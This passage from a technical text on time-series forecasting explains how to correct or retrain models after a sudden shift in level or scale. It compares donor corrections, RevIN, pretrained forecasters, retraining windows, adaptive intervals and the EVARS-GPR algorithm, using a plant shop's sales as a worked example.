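Every correction so far needs at least one observation from after the shift. Sometimes a forecaster knows that a shock has happened but has no such data yet. Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, present software that estimates the effect from similar past shocks in other series or periods, which they call donors:

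corrected forecast = original forecast + Σ wⱼ · α̂ⱼ

Here α̂ⱼ is the estimated effect in donor j, and wⱼ is its weight. By default, the weights are positive, sum to one, and make the weighted average of the donors resemble the target in chosen features before the shock.

In one example, the software forecasts the share price of the oil company ConocoPhillips for 9 March 2020, the day oil prices crashed, using data up to 6 March. The donors are five episodes from 2008 and 2014, and two of them receive almost all the weight. The correction lowers the forecast from $44.73 to $39.11. The actual price was $34.07, so the correction removes about half the error.

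The result depends heavily on which donors the analyst picks. For the variance of a US financial-sector fund after the 2016 election, donors from past elections alone gave a forecast of 0.00023, while a set that mixed one election with two episodes from the Brexit vote gave 0.00152. The squared return the next day was 0.00175. Wang and Eck stress that these are single retrospective forecasts and don't show that the method improves accuracy in general.

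A shop in a chain could use other branches as donors. Transferring percentages would work better than transferring amounts, since 50 extra plants a day that a large branch would barely notice could overwhelm a small one. For ordinary daily forecasts, the shop's own errors soon become a better guide than the donors.

### Scaling and differencing inside the model

A model can also adjust to the target's size by itself. In per-series scaling, the forecaster divides each series by its own mean μ, or subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation σ:

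x̃ = x/μ  or  x̃ = (x − μ)/σ

Dividing by the mean fixed Islam and Mohammed's models, but it helps little when a series changes size over time. μ normally comes from the training data, so the shop's μ would stay at 100.

Recomputing μ from the last 28 days fixes this slowly. Suppose the model forecasts each weekday as a fixed percentage of the recent mean. One week after the rise, the mean of the last 28 days is 112.5, so the forecasts are still 25% too low. They are 17% too low after two weeks and correct only after four. A seven-day mean would recover in one week, but the forecasts would be noisier.

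Differencing takes the new level from a single past value. A model of seasonal differences forecasts the change from the same day last week, then adds last week's value. In the shop, the expected change is zero when sales are stable, so the forecast is simply last week's sales. This is the same as the weekday model f with an intercept correction from the same weekday:

f + (yₜ₋₇ − f) = yₜ₋₇

Both methods therefore recover after one week, but their RMSE is 28.3 instead of 20 even in years without a shift. If the shop forecasts more than a week ahead, it has to use sales from two weeks earlier, and recovery takes a week longer. Differencing the logarithms makes any change that the model forecasts proportional to the target's size. Differencing also largely solves the ceiling problem for regression trees, because the leaves no longer have to represent the target's size.

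### Reversible instance normalisation

Neural networks usually make forecasts from a window of recent values, called the look-back window. Reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, rescales each window by its own statistics and restores them in the forecast. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2022. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, write it as

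x̃ = α(x − μₓ)/σₓ + β

ŷ = σₓ(f(x̃) − β)/α + μₓ

where μₓ and σₓ are the mean and standard deviation of the window x, and f is the network. The numbers α and β are the same for every window, and the network learns them in training.

Normalisation of this kind makes the forecasts follow a change of scale exactly. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, restate the result for forecasters. For any a > 0 and any b, the whole forecasting procedure F satisfies

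F(ax + b) = aF(x) + b

If every value in the window is multiplied by a and then increased by b, the mean becomes aμₓ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσₓ, so the normalised window does not change. The network therefore produces the same output, and restoring the new mean and standard deviation gives a times the old forecast, plus b. For example, if all sales in the window are 1.5 times as large, the forecast is also 1.5 times as large.

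The result holds only when every day in the window comes from after the shift. On the Wednesday of the alarm, a 28-day window contains 25 old days and three new ones, and its mean is 105. The forecasts stay near that level unless the network has learned in training to follow a step. A network trained on many series with similar jumps may recover sooner, because the normalised window still includes the step.

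#### What each part contributes

Berthelier and colleagues removed parts of RevIN one at a time to see which matter. They used PatchTST, a widely used forecasting network, and tested it on later dates and on users or sensors absent from the training data. The table gives mean squared errors for forecasting 24 steps from the previous 168.

| Data | No normalisation | One mean and standard deviation for all data | RevIN | RevIN, with the training loss on normalised values |
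|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 61.16 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Solar power | 2.74 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Road traffic | 14.44 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.27 |

Removing α and β left these errors unchanged to two decimal places. Computing the training loss on normalised values helped, most clearly for electricity. Berthelier and colleagues suggest that the network then gives small and large series equal weight.

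Much of the gain in the table comes from differences in size between users. The results for electricity users who were in the training data are closer to a shift over time, because only the dates were new. The benefit there is smaller but still large. RevIN reduced the error from 20.56 to 8.52, and the changed loss reduced it further to 4.91.

On the traffic data, RevIN was 12% worse than ordinary normalisation. Traffic levels were similar across sensors and dates, so there was little shift to correct, and removing each window's level threw away useful information.

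#### Where RevIN fails

The clearest failure comes when the shift falls inside the forecast window. If the shop makes a 14-day forecast on Sunday evening and sales rise on Monday, every value in the look-back window comes from before the increase. RevIN restores the old mean, and all 14 forecasts are too low. *Noise or Signal?* (Fu and Yang, 2025) makes the general point that RevIN relies on past statistics to represent the future, which fails at a change point. No method that uses only the target's past values can avoid this error.

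RevIN also can't help when the right forecast depends on the level it removes. Suppose the processor load on one server has risen from 20% to 40%, and on another from 45% to 90%. After normalisation the two windows are identical, so the network forecasts the same pattern for both, but only the first server has room for its load to double again. Berthelier and colleagues give a similar example with a signal that saturates.

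More generally, they conclude that RevIN doesn't correct what they call a conditional shift, which is a change in the relation between the look-back window and the values that follow it. A model could easily learn a fixed difference between past and future levels, but they found that real data rarely have one. The extra layer they designed to handle such differences cut the error by 15% on artificial data but didn't work on real data.

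Fu and Yang report the most severe failure. Adding RevIN to DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, raised its mean squared error on an electricity dataset from 13.3 to 104.0. Replacing RevIN's mean with the median, and its standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), lowered the error to 12.9. They attribute the failure to extreme outliers.

This is hard to reconcile with the huge improvement on electricity data in the table above. Data cleaning may explain much of the difference. Berthelier and colleagues removed windows in which all values were identical, usually because zeros stood for missing data, and dropped several users with many gaps. A constant window has a standard deviation of zero, and dividing by a number close to zero produces enormous values. Fu and Yang report that the standard deviation in their electricity data was on average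 500 million times the median absolute deviation, which is plausible only if many windows were almost constant. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation isn't certain, but removing or flagging constant windows before using RevIN is sensible.

The median responds slowly to a real shift. It stays close to the old level until new values fill about half the window, which means nearly two weeks for a 28-day window. The mean starts to move on the first day, but it also moves after the coach party's visit.

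Zhang and Xiao (2026) point out that RevIN and most of its successors only shift and rescale the data. Their paper, *NoRIN*, adds a nonlinear transformation that compresses extreme values, and reports lower errors than four standard methods across 90 combinations of model, dataset and horizon. Rescaling is enough to correct a pure scale shift, so the extra step should matter mainly for series with frequent spikes.

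### Do pretrained forecasters need a retraining trigger?

A pretrained forecaster, also called a time-series foundation model, learns from a large collection of other series. Examples are Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines zero-shot forecasting as giving such a model the recent history of a new series, called the context, and having it forecast the series without re-estimating the model's parameters.

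Bell, Carfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *CLOUDADV* that such models need no retraining trigger when a server's behaviour changes, because they have no server-specific parameters to become outdated. Their system recommends sizes for rented cloud servers. In a case study of seven machines, its recommendations cut the simulated monthly cost from about $1,503 to $708. This result concerns the quality of the recommendations, so it is only indirect evidence about how forecasts recover after a shift.

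For a pure change of scale, the argument is sound once the context contains only data at the new level. Both Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 normalise their inputs. When Bishi and colleagues doubled every value in a real series, Chronos-2's forecasts doubled exactly. Adding 1,000 to every value changed Chronos-2's relative error by 0.78%, which they attributed to low-precision arithmetic. The deviations in TimesFM 2.5 were negligible.

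They then tested both models on three sets of road-traffic data, comparing weekdays with weekends, peak hours with quieter ones, and one group of sensors with the rest. In seven of the nine comparisons, errors stayed the same or fell. But errors rose by up to 29% on weekend traffic in San Diego, even though this was the smallest of the three changes in that dataset by the usual statistical distance. That distance mostly measures differences in level and scale, which the models remove. The remaining difference was presumably in the daily pattern.

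The context in the San Diego test covered only 5.3 days, so the context for a Saturday forecast contained no earlier weekend. This can't fully explain the poor forecasts, since the contexts in the other two datasets were even shorter. Trying to adapt a model to the weekend data as they arrived did not fix the forecasts. Selecting forecasts by their timestamps reduced the mean absolute error to 21.6 vehicles per 15 minutes, from 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2. Networks trained on the local data were even more accurate.

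Forecasting is harder just after a shift, when the context holds data from both levels. Bishi and colleagues cite a study of traffic speeds in which errors averaged 3 miles per hour overall but reached nearly 11 during transitions. In *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most pretrained forecasters, on artificial sequences in which a linear relation changed partway through. Errors jumped at the change in every version of the model, but fell faster when the input included the time of the change. Supplying this information to an existing pretrained model also improved forecasts of infectious diseases and of market volatility around US interest-rate announcements, without retraining.

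A change-point detector is therefore still useful with a pretrained model. After an alarm, instead of retraining the model, the forecaster can mark the change, drop older data from the context, or multiply the older data by the scaling factor. Dropping data can make forecasts less accurate. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found that Chronos-2's percentage error on Polish electricity demand fell from 6.7% to 4.4% as the context grew from 5 to 26 days. Multiplying the older data keeps the seasonal pattern, so it looks like the best of the three options for a scale shift.

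Changes in structure may be a greater danger than changes in scale. *TS-Fault (2026)* tested 21 forecasters on data with artificial faults, some of which altered a series' periodicity or the way several series moved together. Three pretrained models were among the most accurate on clean data but had the three highest average errors on faulty data. These faults are far more disruptive than a 50% rise in sales, so the result doesn't contradict the good performance after a change of scale.

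Prediction intervals need separate monitoring. When Michael and colleagues forecast vehicle counts over half an hour, TimesFM's 80% intervals covered only 7% of outcomes. Coverage for Chronos-2 and TiRex, another pretrained model, stayed within six percentage points of 80%. Michael and colleagues left concept drift to future work, so these failures occurred without any deliberate shift.

Many users also fine-tune a pretrained model by training it further on their own data. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) found that this consistently improved accuracy. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains were often small and could disappear on small or complex datasets. A fine-tuned model has parameters fitted to the old data, so Bell and colleagues' argument does not apply to it.

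### Adjusting past data to the new level

Another approach is to change the history that the model learns from. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ARIMA_PLUS*, describe how the forecasting tool in Google's BigQuery database does this. After removing holiday effects, outliers and seasonality, the tool takes the following steps:

1. Make a short forecast from each past date, using only earlier data, and add up its errors. An unusually large total marks the possible start of a change.
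2. Repeat this on the reversed series to find where the change ended.
3. Fit one straight line to the stable data before the change and another to the data after it, and test whether they differ.
4. If they do, subtract the difference in level and slope from the older data, so that they line up with the recent data.
5. Treat the values during the change as missing, and interpolate them.

The tool then fits its trend model to the adjusted series. This is technically retraining, but the tool fits a separate model to each series anyway and can forecast 100 million series in an hour and a half.

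The adjustment keeps years of history usable at the new level. For a scale shift, however, it has the same weakness as adding 50 to every forecast. It raises an old Saturday's sales from 140 to 190, but Saturdays now average 210. Running the procedure on the logarithm of sales would avoid this.

The method also works better once later data are available than in the first days after a shift. Near the end of a series, a jump could be an outlier or the start of a new level, and the tool has only earlier data for telling them apart. It replaces apparent outliers there with interpolated values, so it could remove the first days of a real shift. Cheng and colleagues report that the whole procedure was more accurate than many established models across 42 public datasets, but the step adjustment may have contributed little to that result.

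### Adaptive prediction intervals

Correcting the forecast moves the centre of a prediction interval but leaves its width unchanged. If the noise has grown in proportion to sales, the forecaster can multiply the width by the scaling factor too, which widens the shop's interval from 40 units either side to 60. But if the noise still has a standard deviation of 20 units, the wider interval covers 99.7% of days instead of 95%, and the shop will hold more stock than it needs.

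Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the width according to how often the interval misses. Ordinary conformal prediction sets the width from past errors. For a 95% interval, it uses the distance that 95% of those errors did not exceed. The adaptive version changes this percentage after every observation:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ)

Here α is the intended share of misses, such as 0.05, and missₜ is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The next interval uses the 1 − αₜ₊₁ quantile of past absolute errors. With a step size γ of 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the interval. A success raises αₜ by 0.0005, so 19 successes cancel out one miss.

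Whatever the data do, after T observations the actual share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With γ = 0.01, this limit is 26 percentage points after a year of daily forecasts, which is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.05, it is 5.5 points, but the interval becomes unstable. A single miss turns a 95% interval into a 99.75% interval, and a second consecutive miss makes αₜ negative, which makes the interval infinitely wide.

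The guarantee covers only how often the interval misses, so a wide interval around a biased forecast can satisfy it. If the shop left its forecasts at the old scale, a 95% interval would have to extend about 87 units on either side instead of 40, and most sales would fall in its upper half. If the shop corrects the forecast first, the adaptive rule only has to adjust for the change in noise.

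## Retraining: which data to use and how often

Five days after its sales rise, the shop might have 100 days of data from before the change and five from after. It can refit its model on all 105 days, on a moving window such as the last 28 days, on only the days since the change point, or on all days with less weight on older ones. Including days from before the change pulls the estimates towards the old level, but leaving them out makes the estimates noisier.

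### Bias against variance

The trade-off is easiest to see for a target with no weekly pattern and a model that forecasts a single average. Suppose there are n₁ old observations and n₂ new ones, the mean moves by d between them, and the noise has variance σ² throughout. The average of all the data misses the new mean by d·n₁/(n₁ + n₂), and its variance is σ²/(n₁ + n₂). The average of the new data has no bias, but its variance is σ²/n₂. The two are equally accurate when

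(n₁/(n₁ + n₂))² · d² + σ²/(n₁ + n₂) = σ²/n₂

which simplifies to

d²/σ² = (n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂)

With 100 old days and five new ones, the right-hand side is 0.21, so the break-even shift is 0.46 standard deviations. The shop's noise has a standard deviation of 20 plants a day, which makes the break-even shift 9.2 plants a day. After a larger shift, the new days alone give better forecasts than all 105 days together. With 20 new days, the break-even shift falls to 4.9 plants a day.

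The table gives the RMSE of the next day's forecast, five days after a rise of the stated size.

| Data used | No rise | 5 a day | 9.2 a day | 20 a day | 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 105 days | 20.1 | 20.7 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 51.7 |
| Last 28 days | 20.4 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 45.8 |
| Weights fading by 5% a day | 20.3 | 20.6 | 21.5 | 25.5 | 43.6 |
| Five new days only | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 |
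| Best possible weights | 20.1 | 20.5 | 21.0 | 21.6 | 21.9 |

When the forecast is a single average, dropping old data unnecessarily adds less than 2 plants to the RMSE, while keeping it after the level rises by 50 adds about 30. Forecasts from the moving window and the fading weights eventually reach the new level, but after five days they are still much closer to the old one.

The last row uses a formula derived in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2011), which gives each old observation 1/(1 + n₁d²/σ²) times the weight of a new one. At the break-even shift this factor is 1/22, so the 100 old days together count for slightly less than the five new ones. After a rise of 50 it is 1/626, so the old days hardly affect the forecast.

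Smoothly fading weights are optimal when the level instead moves a little every day. By the same paper's formulas, a fade of 5% a day suits a level that moves randomly by about one plant each day.

The best weights depend on the date and size of the shift, which the forecaster has to estimate. When Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries, methods that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. Exponential weights and weights averaged over all possible break dates did well. But growth figures arrive only quarterly, and a shop with a clear alarm can date its shift much more precisely.

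### Choosing a window when the shift is uncertain

At the break-even point, the true shift equals one standard error of the difference between the old and new averages. A forecaster needs to know whether the shift is larger than this, but an ordinary test for a break only checks for any shift at all. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) tests against the break-even size instead. If the forecaster knows the date of the change, this raises the 5% critical value of the squared test statistic from 3.84 to 7.00. With 100 old days and five new ones, the shop would need a difference of about 24 plants a day before dropping the old data, compared with 18 under the ordinary test. In a large collection of US economic series, Boot and Pick found that breaks that matter for forecasting were two to three times rarer than a standard test suggested.

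Their test keeps the old data unless there is strong evidence against using them. That is reasonable for a model with many parameters, but the table above suggests that it is too cautious for a single average, where discarding the history by mistake does little harm.

Old data are also more useful if the noise grows at the change, because they are then more precise than the new data, as Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*. If the shop's noise rises from 20 to 30, the break-even shift after five days is 13.9 plants instead of 9.2. If the noise falls to 10, the break-even shift is 4.2. An upward scale shift therefore justifies keeping old data slightly more often than a downward one, although a rise of 50 plants a day is far above all three of these values.

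Pesaran and Timmermann compared several practical methods for forecasting after a break, running 5,000 simulations of each scenario. No method was best in every scenario. Estimating the break date first worked best after large breaks, but averaging forecasts from windows of many lengths often did better after small ones. Calculating the optimal number of pre-break observations to include was usually slightly worse than using only post-break data, because the calculation needs estimates of both the date and the size of the break. The simulated breaks changed the dynamics or the variance but not the long-run mean, so the rankings may not carry over to scale shifts.

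Cross-validation, one of the methods, chooses the window that would have best forecast the most recent observations. It works badly just after a shift. Pesaran and Timmermann compared windows on the last quarter of the sample. For the shop, that would be 26 days, 21 of them from before the rise, so a window full of old data would do well on most of those days.

*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) instead rejects a long window if its estimate fits the most recent data much worse than a shorter window's does. A week after the rise, the shop's 14-day average would be 125 and its seven-day average 150. Noise alone would typically make them differ by about 5, so the method would reject the longer window. In simulations of economic forecasting, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) found that choosing the window from the data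 gave errors close to the full sample's, and reduced RMSE by at least 28% when the relationships had changed.

Simple rolling windows are still worth considering. Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) tested forecasting methods on 60 economic series with breaks and found that no method was consistently best, but rolling windows did well in many cases.

### Why seasonal models need more new data

Each new day of data improves only one of the shop's seven weekday averages, so five days into a rise that starts on a Monday, the model has no new data for Saturdays or Sundays. After a week, with one new day per average, the RMSE is 28.3. The model needs five weeks of new data to reach an RMSE of 21.9, which a single average reaches in five days. In general, estimating p parameters from n observations adds roughly pσ²/n to the mean squared error.

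Pesaran and Timmermann recommend a window with at least two or three observations per parameter, which means 14 to 21 days for the weekday model. This minimum can be far too short for seasonal data. If the model also has an effect for each month, it has 18 parameters, and 54 days of data would satisfy the rule but cover at most three calendar months. A model refitted in spring on those 54 days would have no December data, so it could not account for Christmas.

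Flexible machine-learning models need even more data. A boosted model with 100 trees of 31 leaves each has 3,100 fitted values. The fitting procedure constrains these values, so the model doesn't need thousands of days of new data, but a few weeks are clearly too little.

A pure scale shift multiplies the series by a single factor, so the old data still describe the weekly and yearly pattern correctly. A few new days are enough to estimate the factor, and forecasters can then rescale the old data by it and refit the model.

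### Refitting, re-selecting and updating

Refitting a model re-estimates its parameters but keeps its form, meaning whether it has a trend, which seasonal pattern it uses and which covariates it includes. Re-selecting can change the form as well. Re-selecting is risky soon after a shift because a step in the data can look like a trend. Suppose a series with no weekly pattern averages 100 for 28 days and 150 for the next 28. A straight line fitted to all 56 days slopes upward and forecasts 181 for two weeks later.

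*High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) suggests that the full sample may be best for choosing covariates, even when a shorter or weighted sample is better for estimating their coefficients. The paper also warns that short windows can leave out important history. Before the financial crisis, the windows that forecasters used contained no earlier turbulence, so their models could not learn from it. The paper concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window.

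Some software can also update a model's inputs without changing its parameters. In Nixtla's MLForecast library, one command adds the latest observations and recalculates covariates such as last week's sales. The documentation calls this incremental learning, although the learned parameters stay fixed. After a shift, the update helps an autoregression, which uses recent values as inputs, but not the shop's weekday model.

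Another option for neural networks is to adjust the parameters slightly after every observation. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and no single rate works well both before and after a shift. Exponential smoothing, which applies the same procedure to a single average, illustrates the problem. If the average moves by 2% of each error, the RMSE in quiet times is 20.1, but a week after a rise of 50 the forecasts are still 43 too low. If it moves by 20%, they are only 10.5 too low after a week, but the RMSE in quiet times is 21.1. In a large network, a high learning rate can also overwrite useful patterns from earlier data.

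### Detect-then-adapt training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Concept Shift in Online Time Series Forecasting*, combine small steady updates with a large one after a detected change. Their method, D3A, works as follows:

1. After each forecast, make an ordinary small update. Store the loss (the size of the error) and add the example to a short memory of recent data.
2. Compare the mean of the latest losses with the mean of all losses since the last reset. Raise an alarm if the recent mean is significantly higher. A fall in the losses doesn't count.
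3. After an alarm, train the whole network thoroughly on the recent examples. Mix in a much larger number of older examples, with random noise added to their inputs.
4. Clear the record of losses and start again.

The retraining data includes older examples because the recent ones are too few to train a network, and training on them alone could make it forget everything else. Adding noise to the old inputs makes them more varied, which on average brings them closer to the new ones.

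With a small convolutional network, D3A reduced the mean squared error by about 44% on average over six datasets and three horizons. The gain was uneven, as the results for forecasts 24 steps ahead show.

| Data | Small updates only | With D3A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer temperature, hourly | 0.830 | 0.753 | −9% |
| Transformer temperature, every 15 minutes | 0.258 | 0.193 | −25% |
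| US climate | 0.308 | 0.329 | +7% |
| Road traffic | 0.463 | 0.386 | −17% |
| Weather, every 10 minutes | 0.506 | 0.456 | −10% |
| Electricity use | 11.339 | 5.033 | −56% |

The electricity errors are so large that they dominate the average. Without them, the reduction over all horizons is 16%. The networks normalised all later data with one mean and standard deviation from the warm-up period, so RevIN might have removed part of the electricity error without retraining.

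Zhang and colleagues also ran a more realistic test in which outcomes arrived late, as they do for long-horizon forecasts. D3A still cut the error by 32% for the same network and by 22% for the strongest existing method they tried.

The test in step 2 divides the standard deviation by the square root of the number of all stored losses, while the usual formula uses the number of recent ones. With 1,000 stored losses and a recent window of 100, this makes the score about three times too high, so the stated confidence level doesn't give the real false-alarm rate. The published algorithm also retrains fully at fixed intervals even without an alarm, so detection may not account for all of the improvement.

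Older examples are a more serious problem when the target's scale shifts. The theoretical argument for adding noise assumes that the inputs change but their relation to the target stays the same, and a scale shift changes that relation. If the shop used D3A, the old examples would still train the network to predict 100 sales on a Thursday, however much noise their inputs contained. Multiplying the old targets by the scaling factor would fix this more directly.

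### How often to retrain when nothing in particular has happened

Many companies refit their models whenever new data arrive. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, compared schedules ranging from fully re-selecting the model at every review to never updating it. They used monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and daily Walmart sales from the M5. Intermediate schedules, such as re-estimating some parameters but keeping the model's form, were about as accurate as full updating or more accurate, and required much less computation. Results were similar for popular machine-learning methods.

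*On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) extended the question to global models, which learn from all series at once. Zanotti trained ten of them on 28,298 daily Walmart series and 15,053 weekly series from online sellers, then tested each for a year with retraining intervals ranging from one week to a year.

For most models, retraining frequency made little difference to the accuracy of the point forecasts. Even models that were never retrained lost less than 5%, and on the weekly data less frequent retraining often improved accuracy. One reason is probably that many of the models used recent sales as inputs, so their forecasts could follow the data while the parameters stayed fixed. The accuracy of prediction intervals fell more, and on the Walmart data it fell steadily as retraining became rarer, by up to 5% or 6%.

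Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by 75%, and never retraining cut it by about 90%. On the daily data, the neural networks' computing time fell by only about half, presumably because producing the forecasts took much of it. For a retailer with 200,000 products and 5,000 stores, Zanotti estimates that daily forecasts would cost an average of about $750,000 with weekly retraining and close to $250,000 without retraining.

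In a second study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), Zanotti measured how much the forecast for a given date changes from one day or week to the next. Frequent revisions are expensive if a supplier has already planned production. Retraining less often generally made point forecasts more stable, and Zanotti recommends retraining about every 21 to 30 days for daily data and up to every eight weeks for weekly data.

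For exponential smoothing and ARIMA models, which are fitted to each series separately, retraining less often also made forecasts more stable, but steadily less accurate. This seems to conflict with the findings of Spiliotis and Petropoulos, who mostly studied models of this kind. Differences in study design may explain the conflict, since their intermediate schedules could re-estimate some parameters, while Zanotti's models were either completely refitted or left unchanged.

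After a shift, stability is no longer a virtue. The shop's weekday model makes perfectly stable forecasts while missing a third of sales.

The accuracy results are also weak evidence about the few series that do shift. Zanotti assumed that the data contained no significant concept drift, and an average over thousands of stable series can hide many failures. Suppose 5% of the Walmart series, about 1,400 products, had shifted halfway through the test year as the shop's sales did. If a fixed model missed every shift and a retrained one corrected for each immediately, the fixed model's average error on those products would be nearly twice the retrained model's. Over all series, its average error would be only about 4% higher, which is within the range that Zanotti reports as a minor loss.

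The results also do not show that retraining is useless after a shift, because every retraining used the whole history, which was at least 730 days for the daily data. A week after a rise of 50 plants, a simple average over 730 old days and seven new ones would have moved by only half a plant, so weekly retraining could hardly have helped.

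## Refitting on rescaled history after an alarm: the EVARS-GPR algorithm

Haselbeck and Grimm multiply old sales figures by the scaling factor before refitting the model, so that these figures don't keep the forecasts at the old scale. They call their algorithm EVARS-GPR, short for event-triggered augmented refitting of Gaussian process regression for seasonal data.

EVARS-GPR was motivated partly by the German garden retailer whose potted-plant sales jumped in 2020. In *Time Series Forecasting with Self-Adaptive Gaussian Process Regression*, Haselbeck (2023) compares twelve forecasting models on the retailer's weekly data. All twelve struggled with the jump, even though he refitted them after every new week. He suggests that the few weeks at the new level had little influence among three years of older data.

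### Gaussian process regression

Gaussian process regression bases each forecast on the training observations whose covariates most resemble the new ones. A function called the kernel, k(x, x′), measures the resemblance. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

which equals s² when the covariates are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart. The length ℓ sets how quickly it falls. Other kernels describe straight lines or repeating patterns, and adding or multiplying kernels combines them. The forecast is

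ŷ = k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here y is the vector of training targets, K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of training observations, and k∗ is the vector of kernel values between the new observation and each training observation. σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the shop uses a kernel that equals 10,000 for two days that fall on the same weekday and 0 otherwise. With ten weeks of data and a noise variance of 400, the forecast for a Thursday is 99.6% (100,000/100,400) of the average of the last ten Thursdays. The model therefore nearly reproduces the shop's weekday averages.

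Each forecast also comes with a variance, which gives a prediction interval. The variance depends on the covariates and the kernel but not on the targets. A refit that keeps the kernel and noise settings therefore leaves the interval's width unchanged, even when the noise has grown along with sales.

Fitting the model requires inverting a matrix with one row for every training observation. The time this takes grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the history makes it about eight times as long. Frequent refitting therefore takes a lot of computation, which is a reason to wait for an alarm.

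### The loop

Before going live, the forecaster chooses the kernel and other settings on past data. Haselbeck and Grimm warn users of their code that this search may take several days. EVARS-GPR then repeats the following steps for each new observation:

1. Forecast the next value with the current model.
2. Once the true value is known, subtract the value one season earlier and pass the difference to ChangeFinder, which scores how surprising recent values are. If the score stays below its threshold, keep the current model.
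3. After an alarm, estimate the scaling factor η by comparing the latest values with the same part of earlier seasons.
4. Compare η with η_old, the factor used for the last refit, which starts at 1. If |η − η_old|/η_old is 0.1 or less, keep the current model.
5. Otherwise, take up to ten seasons of the original data, multiply every target by η, leave the covariates unchanged and refit. Store η as the new η_old.

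Step 4 also handles the end of a shift. When sales return to normal, η falls from 1.5 to about 1, and the next refit uses the history at its original scale.

By default, the window for η is a tenth of a season, with a minimum of two observations, and the comparison uses two earlier seasons. ChangeFinder's discount is 0.4, so an observation from five steps ago has 8% of the weight of the newest one. Its threshold is the 70th percentile of the scores in the training period. About 30% of ordinary observations would exceed that, so step 4 has to reject most of the false alarms.

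Haselbeck and Grimm also tried replacing the multiplication in step 5 with methods that create artificial observations. One method drops some of the common target values, copies the rare ones and adds random noise to the copies. Another also interpolates between similar rare observations. They settled on plain multiplication, which preserves the seasonal pattern exactly.

### EVARS-GPR in the shop

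Suppose the shop runs EVARS-GPR with the default settings and gets an alarm on the Wednesday after its sales rise by 50%. A tenth of a week is less than a day, so the window takes its minimum length of two days. Tuesday and Wednesday together average 285 sales, compared with 190 in the two weeks before, which gives a factor of 1.5. This is 50% above the starting value of 1, so the algorithm multiplies ten weeks of sales by 1.5 and refits. The forecast for Thursday rises from 100 to 150, the new average.

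The multiplication also rescales the three days that were already at the new scale, so Monday's 120 sales, for example, become 180. Because the data also contain nine correctly rescaled Mondays, next Monday's forecast is 126 instead of 120, an error of only 5%.

The larger problem comes a week later, when the "earlier seasons" begin to include data from after the shift. The table assumes average sales, an alarm every Wednesday and a model that forecasts each weekday's average.

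| Wednesday evening | Last two days | Same days in the two earlier weeks, averaged | Factor | Change from last factor | Forecast for Thursday (true average 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 285 | 190 | 1.5 | +50% | 150 |
| Week 2 | 285 | 237.5 | 1.2 | −20% | 126 |
| Week 3 | 285 | 285 | 1.0 | −17% | 110 |

Within two weeks, the algorithm would undo most of its correction. The factor would then stay near 1, so only refits caused by noise would bring the forecast back up. The shop can avoid this by taking the comparison weeks from before the first alarm and multiplying only the sales from before the change point. Neither modification is part of the published algorithm.

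The default window is also too short for the shop's noise. In a quiet period, the two-day factor has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so more than half of all false alarms would pass the 10% check. Haselbeck notes that an unjustified rescaling can make the model worse. With a seven-day window and a threshold of 25%, fewer than one false alarm in a hundred would pass, but the shop would ignore a 20% rise.

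The algorithm works better when the season is a year, because the comparison seasons stay free of the shift for twelve months. But the 10% check can still stop the correction early. For weekly sales with a yearly season, the window is five weeks. If sales rise by 50% and alarms come every week from the second week on, the estimated factors are 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The factor of 1.2 triggers a refit, but 1.3 doesn't because it is only 8% above 1.2. The factor of 1.4 triggers another refit, but 1.5 is only 7% above 1.4, so the model keeps 1.4 and its forecasts stay about 7% too low.

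### Results on simulated shifts

Haselbeck and Grimm tested EVARS-GPR on their 67 simulated scenarios, which had seasons of 25 to 100 observations. Averaged over all scenarios, EVARS-GPR's RMSE was 0.549 times that of the same model without updates. It never did worse than the model without updates.

The gain was largest for large, long shifts. Short or small shifts were the hardest because ChangeFinder often had trouble detecting them. Speed mattered less than size and duration, but slow shifts also delayed the alarm. The high discount may be part of the reason, since a detector that gives little weight to all but the last few observations soon adapts to a gradual rise.

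The average of 0.549 is probably optimistic, because Haselbeck and Grimm used the same scenarios to choose the detector, the rescaling method and all the default settings.

### Results on real data

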